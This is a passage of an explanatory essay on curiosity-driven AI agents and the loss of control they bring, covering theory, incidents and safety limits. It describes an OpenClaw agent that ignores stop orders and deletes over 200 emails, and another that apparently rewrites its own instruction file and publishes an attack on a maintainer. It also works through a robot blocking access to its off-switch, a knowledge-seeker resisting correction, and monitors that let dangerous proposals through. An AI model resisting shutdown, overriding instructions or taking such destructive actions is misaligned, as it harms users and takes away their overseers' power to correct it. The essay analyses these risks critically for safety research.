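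These conversations had no environment to investigate, so they are weak evidence about agents like those on the island. Earle and colleagues gave models more to explore by having them play Picbreeder in place of people. The models produced recognisable images, but the human collection was more diverse. People also seemed to take larger leaps. For example, their car descended from a frog, while the models' car came from a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities made their collection more varied but also spread vague, noisy images through it. Earle and colleagues still consider creating a credibly open-ended artificial system an open problem.

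## What does curiosity cost in control?

If the kitchen robot only follows orders, its owner can correct it by giving it a different order. But if it picks its own goals and she stops it from stacking her bowls at night, it may start stacking the glasses instead, because the process that picked the bowls hasn't changed. For lasting control, she has to change how the robot picks goals, by changing the curiosity reward, the goals it can represent or the kitchen it learns in.

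### Three layers of objectives

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three layers of objectives in such a system. Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if someone had wanted it to produce beneficial general intelligence.

| Layer | What it is | In evolution | In the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt | Beneficial general intelligence | A robot that safely picks up useful skills |
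| Explicit incentives | What the algorithm actually rewards | Surviving and reproducing | Learning progress |
| Agent's own incentives | What the resulting agent comes to pursue | Food, sex and much else | Perhaps opening containers |

In most machine learning, the first two layers are nearly the same. A developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended system, the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Evolution, for example, selects for survival and reproduction, and intelligence is only one of a great many ways organisms achieve them.

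The third layer can stop matching the second when circumstances change. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Similarly, a robot rewarded for learning might develop a habit of opening containers because the ones in its first kitchen usually held something new. That habit could be dangerous in a house with a medicine cabinet, and the owner wouldn't find it by reading the reward formula.

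Ecoffet and colleagues don't think this separation is purely bad. People use birth control, question their own desires and care about justice, none of which maximises reproduction. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond what evolution rewarded. That may be true, but they are judging from the agent's side. The owner of a curious robot is in evolution's position, with no guarantee that she will like what the robot comes to pursue instead.

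### Can anyone steer the process?

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's job to regulating an economy or allocating research funds. A regulator who taxes a pollutant can expect less of it without knowing which factory will find a cleaner method. They suggest that open-ended systems may have similar high-level regularities, which designers could learn to use even though they can't predict the details. For example, it was much easier to predict which activities the island agents would take up than in what order.

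The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. One likely reason for the difference is that a breeder examines each generation and chooses which animals reproduce, whereas nobody could remove the toads once they had spread. If so, control depends less on predicting the outcome than on being able to select again before the results spread.

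It is also unclear how much would stay the same if evolution started again. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human-level intelligence probably wouldn't reappear, but Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence so far inconclusive.

One proposed test for artificial systems is to give a separate controller program an exact description of the outcome researchers want, and train it to choose incentives that lead an open-ended system there. If the controller failed even in simple worlds, designers would have little hope of doing the same job by intuition. Even if it succeeded, people would still have to write down exactly what they want, which is hard.

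Any steering would probably have to continue for as long as the system runs. Sheth and colleagues point out that guidance that works early on can stop working as the agent and its surroundings change. For example, a rule to stay away from the hob is no longer enough to protect the kitchen once a robot learns to use the microwave.

### An agent that must try everything

Exploration can also be costly without any change in the agent's motives. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with a very strong guarantee, which is that they eventually act as well as possible in any environment a computer program could describe. In symbols,

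V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V(h) is the reward the agent can expect from now on, and V\*(h) is the most that any agent could expect from the same point. Both values are between 0 and 1. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so a robot that has locked itself in a cupboard counts as optimal if no action would increase its expected reward.

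The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven": no course of action leads to almost perfect rewards for ever. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the robot presses a certain red button ten times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance.
2. Imagine a second kitchen that is identical, except that an eleventh press brings perfect rewards for ever.
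3. The robot never presses the button again, so it has the same experiences in both kitchens and behaves the same way.
4. In the second kitchen it therefore misses perfect rewards for ever, and by the No Heaven assumption what it gets instead falls short by more than a negligible amount. This breaks the guarantee.
5. So a robot with the guarantee must keep pressing the button, however many times it has already done so. The same goes for any sequence of actions that a program could specify.
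6. If one such sequence has a chance of at least ε of destroying the robot each time, the robot survives n separate attempts with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

The robot can escape this outcome only if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable chance to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". They don't mean the term to cover a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. But a kitchen robot that can't destroy itself by any sequence of actions probably can't do much in the kitchen.

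The proof applies to any event, not just destruction, so with probability 1 a robot like this will also eventually set fire to the kitchen or injure its owner, unless those things become impossible for it.

### How small risks add up

The last step of the proof also matters for agents without the guarantee. If the robot that keeps trying new things with knives and hot oil had a 0.1 per cent risk of an accident on each attempt, its risk of at least one accident over 1,000 independent attempts would be 63 per cent.

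But the total depends heavily on whether the risk stays the same. The last column of this table shows what happens if the robot becomes slightly more careful, so that each attempt carries 1 per cent less risk than the one before:

| Attempts | Chance of disaster if the risk stays at 0.1% | Chance of disaster if the risk keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
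| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

A robot that learns from near misses can therefore explore indefinitely with a limited total risk. This isn't possible for the agents in the theorem, because they have to keep repeating the dangerous sequence itself, with a risk of at least ε each time. Real attempts are also rarely independent. If the robot has heated oil safely 500 times, the next attempt is probably safer than the first, unless it has been making a mistake that takes a long time to show.

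### Why practical agents can avoid this fate

The theorem establishes what happens eventually, but not when. A robot that works for ten years might never reach the dangerous sequence. Its designers can also give up the guarantee. To keep it, the robot has to take seriously every possibility that a program could describe, including that the eleventh press of a button leads to paradise. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

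Hutter's ideal planner, which maximises expected reward, lacks the guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show this with an example, retold here with coffee machines. The old machine earns the robot 0.5 points per cup. A new machine earns nothing until some unknown moment, after which it earns 1 point per cup for ever. The robot gives the new machine a 50 per cent chance of never working, and it discounts future rewards by 10 per cent per cup. At the start, trying the new machine once is worth 0.5875, on a scale where staying with the old one is worth 0.5. But if the new machine fails a test at step 100, the chance that it will ever work is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the robot should stay with the old machine. It may miss a machine that would have started working the next day, but it also stops taking risks.

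Curiosity rewards don't provide the guarantee by themselves either. A robot that earns its reward from prediction error may stay at the faulty light and never go near the oil. Cohen and colleagues describe three agents as meeting some version of the guarantee, and two of them explore to gain information. These two explore less as they learn but never stop completely, and all three agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. The paper's alternative is an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as that mentor.

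The problem doesn't show up in many experiments because the agent can always start again. When an agent in Crafter died, it restarted on a new map, and much of reinforcement-learning theory likewise assumes that an agent can get from any situation back to any other. Tuning a method on such worlds doesn't make it treat a fatal mistake as worse than a slow route. The theorem shows what goes wrong when people apply that method's guarantee to a world without restarts.

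### Does curiosity lead to power-seeking?

Cohen and colleagues' agents are dangerous mostly because of what they try. An agent that tries to keep people from limiting it would threaten control more directly. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that curiosity can produce this behaviour too. Earlier work, such as a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, had treated power as a means to reward, because an agent with more resources and options can usually earn more reward, whatever the reward is for. Hayashi and Takahashi claim that an agent may also seek power for its own sake, as a direct result of maximising empowerment, which is its influence over what it will observe.

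They start from Self-AIXI, a version of Hutter's ideal planner that learns by predicting its own actions. For this agent they derive a formula that amounts to

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap

where the gap measures how far the agent's current policy is from the best one. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero. They conclude that learning to act optimally also maximises empowerment, and that the agent will therefore seek situations that give it many options.

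The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Suppose the robot is in a corridor where it can only turn a lamp on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the gap is 0.4, the formula gives 0.6, which rises to 1 as practice closes the gap. The next room has a panel of four buttons that each do something different, which would give the robot 2 bits. Closing the gap makes the robot better at using the influence it has in the corridor, but gives it no reason to go to the panel. To explain why it would go, Hayashi and Takahashi add that maximising reward often requires an agent to seek control. That may well be right, but it is the older argument that agents seek power as a means to other goals.

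If designers reward empowerment directly, the conclusion follows easily. A robot that is switched off has no influence, so its empowerment is zero. Suppose it has ten steps left at the four-button panel and expects its owner to switch it off after the next one. If it cooperates, it collects 2 bits. If it uses one step to block the way to its switch, it can collect 2 bits on each of the other nine, or 18 in total. But an agent that seeks influence doesn't always try to take control. The empowerment agents in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world settled in a safe spot and stayed there.

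Hayashi and Takahashi use "empowerment maximization" and "curiosity-driven exploration" almost interchangeably, but most curiosity rewards measure something else:

| Reward | What more control does for the robot | Does the reward run out? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Nothing in itself; the faulty light pays better than a reliable switch | Not at anything random |
| Learning progress | Gives access to new things to learn | Yes, as the robot masters each one |
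| Information gain | Allows more informative experiments | Yes, as its beliefs settle |
| State entropy | Gives access to more places | No |
| Empowerment | Is itself what earns the reward | No |

Only the last reward makes control a goal in itself, but the others can still make control useful, just as a reward for delivering mugs can, because a robot that is switched off can neither learn nor deliver anything. The more reward the robot still expects, the stronger this incentive is. After five visits to the coffee machine, a robot rewarded for learning progress could get at most another 0.01 there, so it would lose almost nothing if it couldn't return. In a world with endless things to learn, its incentive to stay switched on would never fade.

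Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist pursuing the truth purely out of curiosity might seek power. The warning is reasonable because there is always more to learn, but the argument that power is a means to learning supports it better than their formula does. They ran no experiments, and they assume an agent with unlimited computing power.

### The deleted emails

Both incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite involved OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's files, accounts and messages. The email deletion happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told her agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than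 200 emails.

Yue sent the agent orders to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she later called it a "rookie mistake", because weeks of success with a small test inbox had made her overconfident. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the much larger size of her real inbox triggered compaction, the compression of the agent's context. Sheth and colleagues present the loss of her instruction during compaction as established, but it is Yue's own explanation, and it doesn't fully account for the agent ignoring her later orders to stop.

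Curiosity is an unlikely cause. The agent had an assigned task, and an agent looking for new information would have had more reason to read the emails than to delete them. Yue lost control because the agent could delete emails without a separate confirmation, worked faster than she could react, and didn't obey messages from her phone. A program that asked her to approve each deletion would have prevented the damage even if the agent had lost all her instructions.

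### The self-edited instruction file

The other agent's nightly job reportedly changed its SOUL.md, the file that describes an agent's personality. Sheth and colleagues cite only CrewClaw for this story, but it is not unusual for agents to edit such files. OpenClaw keeps its instructions and memories in seven text files and updates all of them on its own, according to Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*. Sheth and colleagues add that users can install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent change its configuration without asking.

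A similar case is much better documented. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an article attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the agent's SOUL.md, which its anonymous operator had released. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and ended with a statement that the file was "yours to evolve".

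No outsider knows how much of the file the agent wrote. The operator says they gave it little supervision and don't know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared, and much of the text reads like a language model's writing. But some lines contain very human spelling mistakes, and the operator has a motive for playing down their own part. Shambaugh thinks the operator and the agent probably both contributed to the file. He gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an AI. An earlier post on The Shamblog shows that the article appeared eight hours into 59 hours of activity at regular intervals, day and night, which fits an agent running by itself.

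If the agent did edit the file, the three layers were no longer separate. The operator wanted useful contributions to scientific software and used SOUL.md partly to try to get them. An agent that can rewrite such a file can change its future instructions to suit whatever goals it has come to pursue. To do this, it needs memory and permission to edit, but not a reward for learning. The operator had assigned the agent to find and fix bugs. The article was an attempt to shame Shambaugh into accepting the agent's code, so it was a hostile way of pursuing that job rather than a search for something new.

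OpenClaw agents with the same freedom can be passive. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six of them for two weeks and let them change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. By default, the software woke each agent every 30 minutes so that it could act unprompted. The agents very rarely did so, and they kept asking people for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. They were still hard to direct. When the researchers asked for replies to email where appropriate, one agent answered the same messages again and again because nobody had told it when to stop.

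So the incidents are evidence of the risks of autonomy and memory when safeguards are weak. A curious agent with the same access would have the same weaknesses, and it might also encounter more untested situations. Neither incident shows how much risk those situations would add.

### Demonstrated and predicted costs

Experiments that compare agents with and without curiosity are better evidence. In Tinker, Doya and Tani's simulation, curiosity gave the researchers somewhat less control during training, but after the same amount of training, the curious robots followed new commands better. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world, the downside was greater, because curiosity about ice led agents into lava.

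More worryingly, agents on the island with no assigned task had begun interacting with other runs before the researchers added a sandbox. But the researchers didn't test agents with an assigned task under the same conditions, so the study can't show that freedom to choose goals caused this. The "uh-oh moment" in Absolute Zero is even weaker evidence, because it was a passage of text and not an action.

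The more serious problems are predicted rather than observed. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) say that current language-model agents lack intrinsic motivation and work only on external inputs. They welcome engineered curiosity, which could help agents find several ways to solve a problem. But they fear that an agent with a real interest of its own might choose tasks that are useless or far from what people asked for, "potentially allowing agents to escape human control". Choosing useless tasks and escaping control are separate problems. A robot that studies the fridge instead of fetching the mug is useless to its owner, but she can still switch it off. To escape her control, it would also need a way to stop her and something to gain by doing so.

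Researchers could measure part of this loss of control by ordering two agents, identical except that only one has a curiosity reward, to stop at unexpected moments and counting how often each carries on. If the ordinary agent ignored 1 per cent of the orders and the curious one 2 per cent, researchers would need to give each agent about 2,300 orders to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

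## Would a curious AI protect people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk and Jürgen Schmidhuber both expect AI to grow far beyond human control, and neither thinks this has to end badly for people. One of their reasons is that a curious AI would find people interesting. If that were enough to keep people safe, curiosity would make up for some of the control it takes away.

### Musk's argument

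When Musk introduced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the universe. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) quotes his view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He said humanity is much more interesting to a superintelligence than its absence, and probably more interesting than the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes him as preferring this approach to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

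By 2026, Musk was relying on the argument more heavily, because he had given up on control. Early that year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people wouldn't be in charge of an AI vastly more intelligent than them, though they could try to give it the right values. He said an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to know "where will humanity go?" Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* reports that Musk also said robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) reports that in October Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would value human civilisation as something to study. He said it would probably treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by setting boundaries and otherwise leaving them alone.

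Musk reportedly told staff at the coding company Cursor that AI will inevitably escape human control, so his company must build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control the AI, it makes no difference who builds it. But it would matter if the builder could choose what the AI cares about. Musk's plan therefore depends on curiosity, or some other value, leading the AI to protect people after they lose control of it.

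### Schmidhuber's AI scientists

Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that AIs with their own goals will want to build more and bigger AIs. He expects them to go into space, where most of the matter and energy is and where people won't be able to follow. He bets that these AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. In other interviews he has said that they will also be fascinated by life, but mostly interested in one another. Asked whether people might lose control of AI, he said that his message was not exactly reassuring but that he saw little reason to worry.

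In this version, people are safe partly because the AIs are curious about them and partly because the AIs would rather be elsewhere. Curiosity about origins is the weaker protection, because an AI that wanted to know where it came from might need only our archives, just as a historian can study the Roman Empire without any living Romans.

### The argument in steps

Neither man has set the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

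1. Developers can build a superintelligent AI that wants, above all, to understand the universe.
2. The AI will go on wanting this as it learns and changes itself.
3. Such an AI will find people interesting.
4. Leaving people alive and free will always teach it more than anything else it could do with them, or with the space, matter and energy they use.

If all four are true, the AI will protect people even if no one teaches it to care about them. Musk's public remarks mostly support the claim that people are interesting, and few critics would deny that. But an AI choosing what to do with the Earth has options besides keeping people or leaving bare rock.

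### Why interest isn't care

Alexander's main objection, in short, is that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might also let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. *Godseed* (2014) had made the similar point that an AI that maximises its knowledge might torture people to measure how much pain they can bear.

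The reward formulas show why this could happen. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks its owner's goldfish is equally likely to survive or die in warm water. Heating the tank would earn the robot 1 bit of information gain whatever the result, while leaving the goldfish alone would earn it nothing. The formula has no term for the goldfish's welfare, so a designer who wanted the robot to spare it would have to add one.

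Even an AI that liked studying happy people might eventually learn what it wanted to know. Alexander points out that scientists have built colonies of contented rats, seen what happened, and gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. He also doubts that an intact society is the most efficient thing to study, since an AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations.

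A curious AI might also find something else more interesting than people. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying humans, it might start to find sentient lizard-people more interesting. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Musk's point about identical robots, since an AI that wanted variety could build robots that differ from each other.

### An agent that wants only knowledge

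These objections rest on guesses about what a superintelligence would find interesting. Laurent Orseau's *knowledge-seeking agent* makes some of them easier to check, because its goal is an explicit formula. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, modified Hutter's ideal planner so that it needs no teacher to reward it and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define its utility as

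u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and ρ(h) is the total probability it gave at the start to all the possible worlds that are consistent with h. The agent gains utility by ruling worlds out.

Suppose the robot faces three closed cupboards, each equally likely to contain mugs or not. There are eight possible worlds, and at first all of them fit what the robot has seen, so the utility is −1. Opening one cupboard rules out half of them and raises the utility to −1/2. Opening the other two raises it to −1/4 and then −1/8. Reopening a cupboard rules out nothing, so the utility stays the same.

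One advantage of the knowledge-seeking agent is that it has no reason to fake its own observations. Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite what it observes. An ordinary reinforcement learner would use the box to give itself the maximum reward forever, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it to make its observations easy to predict. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explains that a knowledge-seeker can't create new knowledge by faking an observation, because it already knows what it is going to fake. Ring and Orseau argue informally that an agent that already knows its environment would have no reason to use the box this way, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The argument supports Musk's hope that a curious AI would stay in touch with the truth, but it doesn't show that the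 AI would treat people well.

The original agent also counted noise as knowledge. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, dealt with this by using information gain. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, writes the new utility as

u = H(beliefs before the observation) − H(beliefs after it)

where H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Each cupboard now earns the robot 1 bit the first time and nothing after that. In Aslanides's simulated grid world, a source of noise stopped the older kind of agent from exploring, but the new kind explored normally. Alexander worries that a curious AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex. That would be a danger with the older formula but not with this one.

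### Would it keep what it had already learned?

The new formula gives the agent no reason to keep something once it can learn nothing more from it. Suppose a robot of this kind could learn 1,000 bits in total about its owner's habits, and each month it learns half of what is left. It could also turn her bedroom into an observatory, from which it would learn 5 bits a month for as long as the observatory ran.

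| Month | Bits learned from the owner | Bits learned from the observatory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 5 |

At first, the robot finds its owner far more interesting than the observatory, but after seven months it would do better to take her bedroom for the observatory, because its choice depends on how much it can still learn from her.

In practice, a source of information may never run out completely. After 200 steps, Aslanides's agent had long since visited every square it could reach, but it still had a little to learn about them. An agent can't rule out some hypotheses, such as that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Orseau also expected the newer agent to leave a source of information for a while and come back to it later. All of this gives the agent some reason to keep its owner around, but only if it has no better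 use for the space its owner takes up.

### Would it seek more resources?

The agent in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* cares about how much it will know at a distant point in the future, so it can be worth giving up knowledge now to learn faster later. Suppose the robot is in an office building with hundreds of cupboards. It can open one an hour, or it can spend four hours building extra arms and then open three an hour. With n hours available, the two plans earn

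start opening at once: n bits

build the arms first: 3(n − 4) = 3n − 12 bits

Building the arms is better whenever the robot has more than six hours. With ten hours, it would learn 18 bits instead of 10. The same reasoning applies to telescopes, laboratories and power stations. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues that curiosity creates pressure for "capability expansion", since an agent can often learn more by seeing and doing more. This is also why Schmidhuber expects AIs to go into space.

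The agent has a similar reason to survive. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker whose code can be changed from outside must prevent such changes to keep choosing its actions intelligently. They were thinking of threats in the environment, but a programmer trying to correct the agent would be one. Unlike an agent rewarded for empowerment, this one values control only as a way to learn, but its owner would have just as much trouble correcting it.

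### Could anyone instil this drive?

All this assumes that developers can give an AI exactly the goal they have in mind, which Alexander doubts. Suppose trainers reward an AI for acting curious, and it finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to value discovery, or it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve the second goal by emptying the solar system. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Musk's question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

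Orseau had seen this problem. An agent that only wants to predict everything might jump into a trap where every observation is the same. A knowledge-seeking agent would place no value on the trap because it would learn nothing there, so the right formula avoids Alexander's empty solar system. But Alexander argues that both goals could produce the same behaviour in training, and the trainers couldn't tell which one the AI had picked up.

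*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI's curiosity might not last. An AI can work out how useful information would be without enjoying discovery, and even one that started out curious might replace its curiosity with this calculation. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes the same distinction. But the supplement also argues that an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By that reasoning, an AI that wanted knowledge above all else would refuse to give up that goal. Curiosity is more likely to disappear if it is only one of several drives and mostly serves the others.

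### The best replies

The most promising reply is that keeping people would take very little of what an AI could use. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light falls on the Earth. If an AI could use the rest, people would only have to teach it more than it could learn by using the Earth's share as well, even if other things in the universe interested it more. This makes Schmidhuber's version more plausible than it first appears. The reply is much weaker early on, when the AI's factories and power stations would still be on Earth and competing with people for land and electricity.

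People also keep changing. If the owner's new hobbies taught the robot 10 bits a month, she would always be worth more to it than an observatory that taught it 5, but less than one that was teaching it 20 a month after six months. And if the robot already understood how she chose her hobbies, the actual choices might be little more than noise to it.

Extinction is also irreversible, so an AI that might have missed something about people has a reason not to destroy its only source of information about them. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter showed that their agent avoids inescapable traps. But a world without people isn't a trap in their sense if the agent can go on learning about everything else. The AI might also need only a small population, or detailed scans of people.

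A better argument that a curious AI would leave people free is that interfering with them would spoil the evidence. A biologist studying how chimpanzees live in the wild has to leave them there, and an AI studying how free people behave would have to leave some of them free. Musk's comparison to a reserve is apt, but curiosity is one reason people have kept chimpanzees in laboratories as well as in reserves.

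Musk could add concern for people as a second goal. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "expand human consciousness". If that worked, though, concern for people would be protecting them, rather than curiosity. Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this isn't the whole plan.

So the argument depends on its fourth premise, that free people will always be worth more to the AI than any other use of them or their resources. Musk's comparison with asteroids doesn't establish this. Keeping people would take few resources, which makes it more likely that some would survive, but not that they would be free or well treated. A mistake here would also be hard to undo. As Alexander points out, if Musk ordered an obedient AI to be curious and it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI built to be curious above all else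 would have no reason to listen. Musk would presumably answer that nobody can keep a superintelligence obedient anyway, but then he has to get its curiosity right the first time.

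## How can a curious AI be kept within bounds?

If curiosity alone won't make an AI protect people, designers have to limit what a curious AI can do. They can restrict where it explores, which goals it adopts, how much its curiosity counts and how fast it changes. They can also keep testing it and correct what it has learned. Each of these limits prevents some discoveries.

A curious AI might run a chemistry laboratory, planning reactions, ordering chemicals and controlling the robots that mix, heat and measure them. It would choose its own experiments and earn a curiosity reward for learning how reactions work. Its owners would hope it finds things they wouldn't have looked for, but some mixtures explode and some products are poisonous.

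Sheth and colleagues propose many of the possible limits, as directions for research rather than complete solutions. Few of them have evidence from agents that choose their own activities:

| Limit | Evidence from agents without an assigned task |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | In use on the island, but without a controlled comparison |
| Staying near known safe states | Mathematical proofs and simulations |
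| Restricted goal space | In most experiments, but to help agents learn rather than for safety |
| Human approval of goals | Only a proposal |
| Learned judgements of interest | Tests of learning, not of safety |
| Automatic weight on curiosity | Only tests on agents with a task |
| Complexity budget | Only a proposal |
| Repeated safety tests | Only a proposal |
| Memories that people can edit | Tests on the island |
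| An AI with no goals of its own | Only a proposal, still under construction |

### Limits on where the AI explores

A sandbox cuts the AI off from everything outside it. The laboratory's AI could practise in a simulation, where an explosion does no damage. Cloos and colleagues sandboxed the agents on the island by blocking their access to the simulator's source code, other runs and the internet. Some agents had strayed beyond the island before then, but they were only looking around. An agent determined to get out would be a much harder test of the sandbox.

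An AI in a sandbox also can't discover anything about what the sandbox leaves out. The island agents could discover the mid-jump throw only because the code allowed it. A simulation that calculates reactions from the laws of physics can still surprise its programmers, but one that looks up known reactions can't reveal a new one. The AI will eventually need to run experiments with real chemicals.

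In a real laboratory, the AI could stay close to conditions that it knows are safe, and extend them a little at a time. Suppose it is heating a mixture in a sealed vessel that can withstand 10 bar of pressure. At 60°C the pressure is 4 bar, and the chemists are sure that it never rises by more than 0.2 bar per degree. The AI can then calculate how far it may go:

highest safe temperature = current temperature + (10 − current pressure) / 0.2

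| Run | Temperature | Measured pressure | Highest safe temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60°C | 4 bar | 90°C |
| 2 | 90°C | 7 bar | 105°C |
| 3 | 105°C | 9 bar | 110°C |
| 4 | 110°C | 9.8 bar | 111°C |

The AI gets close to the limit without crossing it. More advanced methods use a statistical model that gives every prediction a margin of error, and the AI tries only actions that would be safe even at the pessimistic end of that margin. In 2016, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues tested such a method on a simulated Mars rover that explored while avoiding steep slopes. Huang and colleagues' proof that safe exploration needn't be slower relies on a similar margin.

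The guarantee holds only if the figure of 0.2 bar per degree is right. In some reactions, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, and the pressure shoots up. Using its formula, the AI would then approve a step that bursts the vessel.

Small steps can also keep an AI from reaching some safe conditions. Methane burns in air at concentrations between about 5 and 15 per cent. An AI that starts with pure air and adds methane gradually has to stop before 5 per cent, so it never reaches the mixtures above 15 per cent, which won't ignite either. It could reach them only if someone gave it a second safe starting point, such as pure methane.

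### Limits on which goals it may adopt

The owners could restrict the AI's goal space to measurements of particular reactions, using chemicals on an approved list. The AI then couldn't adopt the goal of acquiring a second laboratory. But restricting its final goals doesn't restrict its subgoals, so an AI measuring an approved reaction might still vent a poisonous gas to free up a vessel. The restriction also rules out questions that nobody foresaw. If the residue in a flask starts to glow, the AI can't investigate it unless someone had already included glowing residues in the goal space.

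Sheth and colleagues also suggest absolute rules that a language model could check, such as a ban on making nerve agents. They acknowledge that rules can't cover every kind of unsafe behaviour.

Human approval is more flexible. The AI may propose any experiment, but a chemist has to approve it before it begins. If the AI makes 200 proposals a day and a chemist spends five minutes on each, the reviews take almost 17 hours. Sheth and colleagues therefore recommend layers of oversight, in which a monitor that is cheap to run checks everything and passes the worrying cases to a more expensive supervisor. If the monitor passes on 20 proposals, the chemist needs only 100 minutes. But if one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 5 per cent of those, a dangerous experiment will get past the monitor about once every 100 days.

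Human approval delays research least where experiments are already slow, as in biomedicine, where a few minutes of thought add little to the time each expensive test takes. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Approval does more harm when reviewers reject ideas they wrongly consider silly. A chemist who rejects only experiments that look dangerous will lose fewer discoveries than one who also rejects those that look pointless.

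A learned judge, like the language model that picks interesting tasks in OMNI, could review proposals much faster. Sheth and colleagues suggest using such judges to estimate risk as well as novelty, but warn that what a model rates as interesting may not match human values. An AI that tries thousands of proposals will also tend to find the ones the judge wrongly approves.

### How much curiosity should count

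Designers can also reduce curiosity by lowering its weight, w, in the formula R = E + wC. MIT CSAIL's *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* describes a 2022 method by Eric Chen, Zhang-Wei Hong, Joni Pajarinen and Pulkit Agrawal for adjusting the weight automatically.

Researchers wanted to solve the problem that curiosity helps an agent in some games and slows its learning in others. Curious agents do well in a game that rewards the player only at the end. But if the same game gives points for every coin and defeated enemy, an agent without curiosity learns quickly, while a curious one wastes time moving around needlessly and visiting every part of the screen.

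The method trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on a combined reward:

combined reward = (1 + α) × E + C

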